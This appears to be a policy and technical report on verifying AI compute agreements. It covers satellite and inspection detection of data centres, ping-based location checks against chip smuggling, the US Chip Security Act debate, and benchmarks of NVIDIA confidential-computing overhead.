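Sensors and taps work only in data centres the verifier knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites would be the first task to become impossible as limits on computing get lower. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s. If each chip ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a site just below this size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day.

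Public information can help but leaves large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the data centres for only 15% of the total, although it searched only for large ones. Intelligence agencies and inspectors could find more. Tracking new chips from the factory would also stop hidden sites from growing, but wouldn't reveal existing ones.

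Because every method has gaps, most proposals combine several. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, four include measurements outside the chip, and three include rerunning declared work. Their own plan would bring all relevant chips into monitored buildings and use inspectors, cameras, sensors and reruns. If the verifier still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, which inspectors can confirm without trusting the chips.

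Each of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' 2025 proposal should eventually be able to verify an agreement on its own, so a failure in one wouldn't defeat the whole system. Five of them are meant to work even if the AI chip's security features fail.

| Layer | Does it rely on the AI chip's security? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | Yes | The maker or owner may have compromised the chip |
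| Network taps | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | No | Measurements are imprecise, and reruns need a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | No | Too few people may know or be willing to speak |
| Staff interviews | No | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | No | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

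Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and physical inspections, and add sensors and taps as engineers build and test them.

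## Location checks and the case against mandatory controls in chips

AI chips could help reveal undeclared data centres if each chip had to prove where it was. US lawmakers want to require this for another reason, to stop smuggling. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have sent many there through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

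The US has come closer to legally requiring location verification than any other chip-based check, so the dispute over it has grown into one over whether governments should require any controls in chips. Some opponents doubt that the technology works, while others fear that governments would move from locating chips to controlling them.

### How a delay limits a distance

GPS is precise, but its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, prefers to measure how quickly a chip replies to a message. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It works as follows:

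1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce, as in an attestation, and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmark servers repeat the test. The chip must be within the maximum distance from every one of them.

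If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* has this limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in empty space and 200,000 km per second in ordinary optical fibre. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limits are:

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km at light speed

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km in fibre

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply in this time. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and even at light speed a signal would need 13 milliseconds to get there and back. The chip therefore can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

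| Round trip from Singapore | Limit at light speed | Limit in fibre | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 16 ms | 2,400 km | 1,600 km | Only if the signal used ordinary fibre |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km | No |

A cautious verifier would use the light-speed limit, because radio links and hollow fibres carry signals almost that fast.

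The owner of a chip can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because an honest owner's traffic may have taken a long route. For example, a reply from a chip in Jakarta to a server in Singapore, about 900 km away, would take 9 milliseconds round trip over a direct fibre, but about 58 if the network sent the traffic through Hong Kong. The verifier would then need a closer server or a better route to confirm the chip's location.

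If a smuggler used a relay in Singapore to forward each nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, the check would catch it because the extra distance would add delay. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could have a small computer in Singapore sign the nonces while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. An enforcement system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

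### What a location reveals about use

A successful check shows that a device with a particular chip's key was within a certain distance of a server at a certain moment. It doesn't identify the user, the model or the data. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check.

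Location checks would mainly help inspectors of AI training determine whether all the chips are accounted for. If a treaty created a register of chips and required each one to reply regularly, inspectors could list the chips that stopped replying, since these might have been moved to a hidden location. Some of those chips would have broken instead, so inspectors would still have to ask for the remains or visit the site.

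Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of delay-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in a third of a millisecond. At that accuracy, a verifier can often tell which country a chip is in but can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, so it would need other evidence to tie an attestation to one building.

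### CSET's comparison of methods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, loses track of most chips after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export.

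Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined the alternatives in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They required an effective method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised the results for Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*:

| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes |
| Inspection by mail or video | No |
| Inventory management software | No |
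| GPS | No |
| Estimating location from the networks a chip connects to | No |
| Timing replies to known servers ("ping-based" verification) | Yes |

All the methods that failed had security weaknesses, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The scenarios varied so much that this result probably doesn't depend on any one guess about costs. But it comes from a model, and nobody has measured how real smugglers would respond. CSET sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

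Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money evading the checks. Some smugglers might give up, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how many. He also considers it impossible to stop all smuggling, so the aim is to disrupt the largest operations.

### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025 NVIDIA began piloting software that estimates which country or region a GPU is in from the communication delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the software required no change to the chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that customers could choose whether to install it and that it used the GPU's confidential computing features. NVIDIA calls the product Fleet Intelligence and also markets it for monitoring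 GPU performance across data centres.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

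Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the leading AI chips of all makes in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA hasn't given a start date for the new requirement or explained what happens to companies that refuse. The signed reports work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not on the H100, even though the H100 can sign attestations.

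A smuggler who controls a GPU has no reason to install the Fleet Intelligence software. The software can still help investigators if NVIDIA or BIS has a list of the chips that should be reporting and follows up on those that aren't. Without that list, investigators can't tell whether a report is missing or the customer never signed up.

NVIDIA's public position on smuggling has changed as well. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips. Opponents of a mandate could argue that the company is now dealing with the problem voluntarily, but supporters could answer that it announced the new requirement three days before the hearing,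 while Congress was considering a law.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May. It would have required chip makers to include location-verification technology in their products before exporting them.

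The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical security. A company could comply through periodic audits at the approved site or ping-based checks, for example, and the Commerce Department would decide which options count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists another option, company attestations, which are a company's own statements and need not involve a signature from the chip.

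The committee also extended the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce sets rules for reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
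| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027 and stronger ones until December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who has no legal training, considers these maximum periods far too long. Rehman also objects that the text allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, which would give an owner time to move chips back before the inspectors arrived.

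Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to include it in the Act with two other export-control measures, and China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

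A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which addresses chip rentals that location checks can't detect. It was not yet law on that date, and its tracking provisions may differ from the March text.

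### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Trade associations also want companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate takes effect. Tech Policy Press argues that interpreting a chip's location would require extensive records and cooperation from other countries, because chips sit inside servers, often in data centres with several layers of owners and contractors.

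The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls the demand for global validation a "Catch-22", since companies won't deploy the technology globally without a mandate. It also argues that data-centre chips already transmit temperature and power data, so adding location would take little extra work. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* cites a working demonstration on an H100, built in a few weeks by a small team of general software engineers using readily available programs. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, two people with direct knowledge said Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres.

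Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA told him the requirements were feasible. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he described the company's reaction in private discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The evidence is therefore the recollection of one participant who wants the bill to pass. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since deployed such software.

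The examples are good evidence that a willing customer can report a chip's location, but weaker evidence that the checks would work against an owner who wants to deceive the verifier. Google has no reason to deceive itself, the H100 demonstration was a prototype, and most Fleet Intelligence users probably want the software to work. The committee text partly allows for this uncertainty by requiring reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. Companies could also use on-site audits for chips in data centres without an internet connection.

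### Backdoors, lost sales and concentrated power

China raised fears that NVIDIA's H20 chip might contain a backdoor (a hidden way to access or control a device) or a kill switch (a way to disable it remotely). The H20 is a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington had agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had one.

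NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's wider case a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). Reber argued that hackers and hostile states would eventually find and exploit any built-in control, however good its purpose. Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen to calls when legally authorized. Researchers found serious flaws, and the plan failed. Reber accepted features such as finding or wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when it was optional, but fits less well now that NVIDIA requires it for some customers.

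Reber also warned that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology. The market objection is that, without this trust, foreign customers would rather buy a competitor's chip than one that reports to Washington or could stop working on its orders. China's response to the H20 partly supports this fear. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip after the regulator's questions, when the tracking requirement was only a proposal. But Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it might have discouraged purchases anyway.

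Foreign governments have a related concern about sovereignty. A country that runs hospitals, banks or military systems on imported chips may not want another government to know where those chips are, let alone be able to restrict them. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. US allies could share this concern, because a future US administration might use the same powers in a trade dispute.

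Concentrated power is also a worry within the US. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), support some uses of computing power in AI policy but warn that badly designed ones could centralise power. Whoever controlled a shutdown system could disable the chips of a business competitor, a political opponent or the cloud provider of a newspaper that criticised them. Even a trustworthy government might lose control of the signing keys, or leave the system to a less trustworthy successor.

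### Reporting, proving and disabling

Disabling a chip is only one of three separate things a control can do, but these objections often treat every control as a kill switch. **Reporting** means a chip or its owner sends information, such as "this GPU is in Malaysia". **Proving** means providing evidence that a sceptical recipient can check, such as a signed reply that arrives too quickly for the chip to be in China. **Disabling** means the chip slows down or stops working when it breaks a rule or lacks permission. O'Gara and colleagues similarly distinguish verifiable reporting from policy enforcement.

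The objections apply to them to different degrees:

| Objection | Reporting | Proving | Disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is unready | Weak for cooperative owners | Stronger, because owners may extract keys | Strong, because the purpose-built designs remain untested |
| It creates a backdoor | Only if the software also accepts outside commands | Only if the software also accepts outside commands | Strong, because outside control is the purpose |
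| Foreign customers will buy elsewhere | Applies | Applies | Applies most strongly |
| It concentrates power | Somewhat, through central records | Somewhat, through central records | Strong |

A location check doesn't need a backdoor, because the chip signs a random number and the verifier needs only the public key and a clock. Unlike the Clipper scheme, it doesn't require anyone to keep a copy of the chip's secret key. Software experts have confirmed that NVIDIA could verify location without weakening its chips' security, according to The Decoder. Like any program that communicates over a network, location software could still contain a flaw that lets an attacker in.

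A location check can also reveal less than a reported address. A customer may object to giving the address of each data centre, but if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that shows the chip isn't in China without identifying the building. A government worried about sovereignty might accept landmark servers on its territory if it had to share only whether each chip passed. Others would then have to trust that government to report the results honestly.

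The bill's sponsors tried to separate proving a chip's location from shutting the chip down. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original bill avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The bill postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study. Opponents can reply that the stage after the study could add requirements that nobody has yet specified.

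They can also point to Foster's own plans. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Under the bill, the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The fear that tracking will lead to disabling is therefore a reasonable political prediction, although tracking doesn't technically require disabling. The objections about power and kill switches apply fully to such a licensing system. Requiring several parties to sign each licence, as some purpose-built designs propose, would make abuse harder but wouldn't remove the ability to shut chips down.

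Supporters argue that verification could increase exports rather than reduce them, because Washington could approve sales to countries it would otherwise consider too risky. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also stresses that the bill doesn't prescribe one technology. The effect on sales depends partly on the buyer. A cloud company in Malaysia might welcome a check that helps it obtain the newest GPUs, while a Chinese company that can't legally buy them gains nothing from it.

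The March text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because inspectors under a future AI treaty could start from it. Other governments might object to it even if no chip could be disabled remotely, because it would show the US where their most advanced computing is, and they would have no equivalent record of American data centres.

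## What confidential computing costs, and how far it scales

A location check takes milliseconds, but a chip has to stay in confidential mode for as long as anyone wants to attest its work. If confidential mode slowed AI work much, developers would resist a rule requiring it, and governments would worry about handicapping their own companies. NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of normal performance. In the tests behind this claim, B300 GPUs running a model with 397 billion parameters lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of their throughput in tokens per second, with an average loss of about 4% across the 14 results.

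Three other 2026 studies, all from companies that sell confidential hosting, report a much wider range of performance losses. Confidential.ai published Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Tinfoil published Verma and Drean's *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), and Yin and Wang work for Phala. These companies benefit if customers consider the losses acceptable, but they also bear the losses themselves, and all three studies report some large ones.

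| Study | GPUs | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput | Not reported |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to 8 B200s | 1–3% lower throughput if well configured, 30–40% if not | 10–13% more time per step |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% lower throughput before fixes | Not reported |
| Verma and Drean | Up to 8 B300s or H200s | From 1% to over 100% more time per token | 18–32% lower throughput |

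### Paired runs on B200 and B300 servers

Asad and Grunseid ran each job twice on one server with eight B200s, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once with both Intel TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode turned on. The disks, model and GPUs stayed the same.

| Job | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model with standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower throughput |
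| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model with improved software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model with improved software | 4 | 1.5% lower throughput |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% lower throughput |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model | 8 | 11% more time per step |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 13% more time per step |
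| The same training in 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% more time per step |

The 1.5% and 3% results are medians of five runs in each mode, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt, and this exchange makes up a larger share of the work when answers are short. Even a well-configured service could therefore lose more than 3%.

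Yin and Wang found that, with confidential computing on, a B300 GPU multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. But a B300 lost 13% to 27% of its throughput when serving language models with vLLM, a widely used open-source program. The loss was only 1.1% when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the GPU idle some of the time. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of small ones.

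### Where the time goes

In both studies, confidential mode barely slows computation, because the GPU works on plaintext. The mode adds delay when commands or data pass between the CPU and GPU, or when GPUs exchange encrypted data. This happens rarely in a matrix benchmark but may happen hundreds of times for each new token in a language model.

On Yin and Wang's B300, encrypting data and passing it through the bounce buffer cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Programs normally reduce time spent waiting for transfers by running several at once while the GPU computes. In confidential mode, one program's transfers have to run one after another. Using 16 channels instead of one only reduced the time per tiny copy from 40 to 39 microseconds. The CPU also has to wait for copies that would normally run in the background.

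These delays slow faster GPUs by a larger percentage. If confidential mode adds 2 milliseconds to each step, a 20-millisecond step takes 10% longer, but a step that a faster GPU finishes in 10 milliseconds takes 20% longer. Yin and Wang saw this pattern on two Blackwell products, where the same workload lost about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. They had to use a newer version of vLLM on the B300, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference.

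Confidential mode doesn't increase power use. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the GPU drew 543 watts in confidential mode instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting. An inspector who compares power use with declared work would therefore need reference measurements taken in the same mode.

The CPU's own protection also slows inference. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), an ETH Zurich study partly funded by Intel, ran Llama 2 entirely on CPUs. Intel TDX reduced throughput by about 5% to 11% on one processor. Across two processors in the same server, the loss was 12% to 24%, partly because the server encrypts data passing between them. Losses on an H100 GPU were 4% to 8%.

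The same study found that a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when running a small model with few requests, so an auditor running a few small tests might not need a GPU. CPUs had appeared far more expensive in Schnabl and colleagues' audit prototype, but it used only four CPU cores. Chrapek and colleagues used newer processors with special circuits for matrix arithmetic.

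### The cost of 181 commands

Each command that the CPU submits to the GPU starts a small program, such as a matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. They then built a test program that imitates how a language model produces one token for each of eight requests. This takes about 181 submissions, so the expected delay is:

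181 × 12 microseconds = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was larger:

| How the program sends its commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| Together, as one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

The simple calculation accounts for only 58% of the added time. Dividing the 3,714 added microseconds by 181 submissions gives an average of about 20.5 microseconds per submission. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and measured about 31 when all eight GPUs were in one confidential group.

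With a CUDA graph, the program records the whole sequence of commands once, and the CPU can then start it with a single submission. In this test, the graph eliminated about 98% of the added time and reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Real serving software often can't put everything into one graph. vLLM splits the sequence at each attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds each, they should add 2.2 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-parameter model with eight requests at once, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. The extra 2.28 milliseconds, close to the prediction, reduced throughput by a third.

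Yin and Wang attribute the loss to a different cause. In their test with 128 simultaneous requests, they traced nearly all of it to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, and found that launching commands couldn't explain it. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. Together, the copies accounted for 1.54 seconds of the 1.56-second slowdown.

Both explanations may be right for their own tests, which used different models, numbers of requests and software versions. Verma and Drean found both slow command launches and copies that held up the CPU. Asad and Grunseid's prediction matches the total delay, but this match isn't direct evidence that submissions caused all of it. The disagreement matters mainly to engineers, because fewer and larger crossings help in either case.

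### Fixes in the serving software

After each step, the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU. Standard software prepares the next step during this transfer, but in confidential mode the scheduler has to wait for the transfer to finish. Moving the wait to a separate thread lets the scheduler continue. Using NVIDIA's version of this fix, Asad and Grunseid reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in ordinary mode.

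Yin and Wang first tried a simpler remedy, turning off vLLM's attempt to overlap the two tasks. Throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in ordinary mode, which recovered 57% of the loss. They then moved the waiting to a separate thread, which raised throughput with 512 simultaneous requests from 5,026 to 5,518, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. The paper's summary says this change closed up to 92% of the gap, but by these figures throughput reached 92% of its ordinary level, closing about half the gap.

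Confidential mode also restricts GPU timers and performance counters. Programs that try to choose the fastest way to do each calculation rely on those timers, so they may pick a slow method. NVIDIA's fix uses a different clock.

Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with vLLM's default method, and 8.4 seconds after they split the transfer among several secure channels and prepared the channels in advance. This could matter in a long training run with frequent restarts. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had required a 287-second load, the loads would have taken 37 hours, or about 3% of the run. At 8.4 seconds each, they would have taken about an hour. A real training run reloads more data than this model's weights, but it can spread that data over many GPUs.

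These results weaken NVIDIA's claim that customers can move a model into confidential mode without changing any code. The model will run, but it may be much slower until someone adapts the serving software. Each change also gives an inspector another version of the software to review and approve.

### Encrypted traffic and the cost of training

When a model spans several GPUs, they must combine partial results many times per step. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers between B200s by 11% to 18%. It slowed small messages more, raising their delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Larger batches of requests don't remove this slowdown, because they also increase the amount of data the GPUs exchange.

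Dividing a model among fewer GPUs can reduce the throughput lost to confidential computing. The 229-billion-parameter model lost half as much throughput on four GPUs as on eight, and its total output on four was 94% of its output on eight. A company could therefore run two confidential copies of this model on an eight-GPU server and get almost twice as many tokens as from one copy using all eight GPUs.

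Blackwell's confidential mode also prevents NVSwitch chips from adding up results from several GPUs as the data pass through. The switches are outside the protected environment and can't read encrypted numbers, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves and send more data to one another.

Encryption probably isn't the only cause of the delay between GPUs. Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 extra microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't. They suspect that the GPU's firmware adds a fixed delay whenever it sets up an exchange in confidential mode.

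This may help explain why the training results differ. Asad and Grunseid attribute their 10% to 13% loss entirely to encrypted communication. But Verma and Drean saw an 18% loss with no NVLink encryption when they retrained all the weights of a 31-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. The loss was 21% for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, the losses rose to about 30% and 32% because the GPUs do less arithmetic for each command and exchange. The two studies also used different models and training software, so neither gives a general figure for training.

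At 13% more time per step, a $100 million training run would cost about $113 million and a 90-day run would take about 102 days. A developer would notice the increase, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold overhead of proving every training step mathematically. It is unclear whether the increase would stay at 13% on a frontier developer's cluster.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first Hopper mode limited confidential computing to one GPU, according to NVIDIA's release notes, but Protected PCIe removed the limit in 2025. Some recent papers, including Ansari's April 2026 review, still describe GPU confidential computing as limited to one GPU.

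NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for confidential containers now includes multi-GPU modes for the H100, H200 and B200, but the RTX Pro 6000 is still limited to a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid got their training results using eight B200s together in confidential mode.

| Scale | What is available | Published performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | Hopper and Blackwell | Many tests of inference |
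| 8 GPUs in one server | H100, H200, B200 and B300 | Several tests of inference, and two studies of training |
| 72 GPUs in one rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 | "Near-native", without figures |
| Thousands of GPUs in many servers | Data must pass through the CPUs | No training result |

NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin rack's performance in confidential mode as "near-native" but says results depend on the workload and configuration. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud company CoreWeave began offering these racks in October 2026. Outsiders may soon be able to test NVIDIA's claim if CoreWeave lets them use confidential mode.

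For inference, eight GPUs may be enough. A company can serve more customers by adding servers, each with its own copy of the model, and the copies don't need to communicate. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which could hold a model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each. But some large services process prompts on one group of servers and generate the answers on another, and have to move a lot of data between the two. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode but didn't measure it.

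### Training across many servers

Frontier training needs thousands of GPUs to work on the same model. In a common arrangement, each group of GPUs processes different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before the next step.

An early attempt to estimate the cost of this in confidential mode gave alarming results. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model. Each time *n* GPUs combine results, the method requires 4 × (*n* − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. GPT-2-XL combined results 142 times per step, so four GPUs needed:

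4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 rounds

Sending the same data in fewer, larger bundles reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about 3 times. But NVIDIA hadn't released suitable drivers, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs. The later tests on real eight-GPU servers showed far smaller losses, so the old figures shouldn't count as evidence about current hardware.

The study does identify a remaining problem with data transfers between servers. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which ordinary clusters use to let a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. The data must instead go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU, passing through a bounce buffer at both ends.

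Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100 virtual machines connected this way, compared with 40 for ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second on the link between the CPU and a B200, and any traffic to another server would have to use that link. The servers would also need to encrypt network traffic, which Chrapek and colleagues say can add up to 90% overhead.

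Suppose each GPU computes for 10 seconds and then exchanges 20 gigabytes with other servers before it can continue.

| Transfer rate | Exchange | Whole step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB/s (ordinary mode) | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | — |
| 10 GB/s | 2.0 s | 12.0 s | 14% |
| 3 GB/s | 6.7 s | 16.7 s | 59% |

This loss would add to the one inside each server. The example is illustrative, since a real developer could compute during part of the exchange or exchange results less often. But it shows why a 13% loss on eight GPUs can't simply be applied to 10,000.

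Hardware support for TDISP, the standard for giving devices direct access to a confidential virtual machine, could remove much of this problem. If both the GPU and the network card supported it, they could exchange data without the bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid say their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. Racks of 72 GPUs would also keep more of the traffic on NVLink, but a frontier run would still need many racks.

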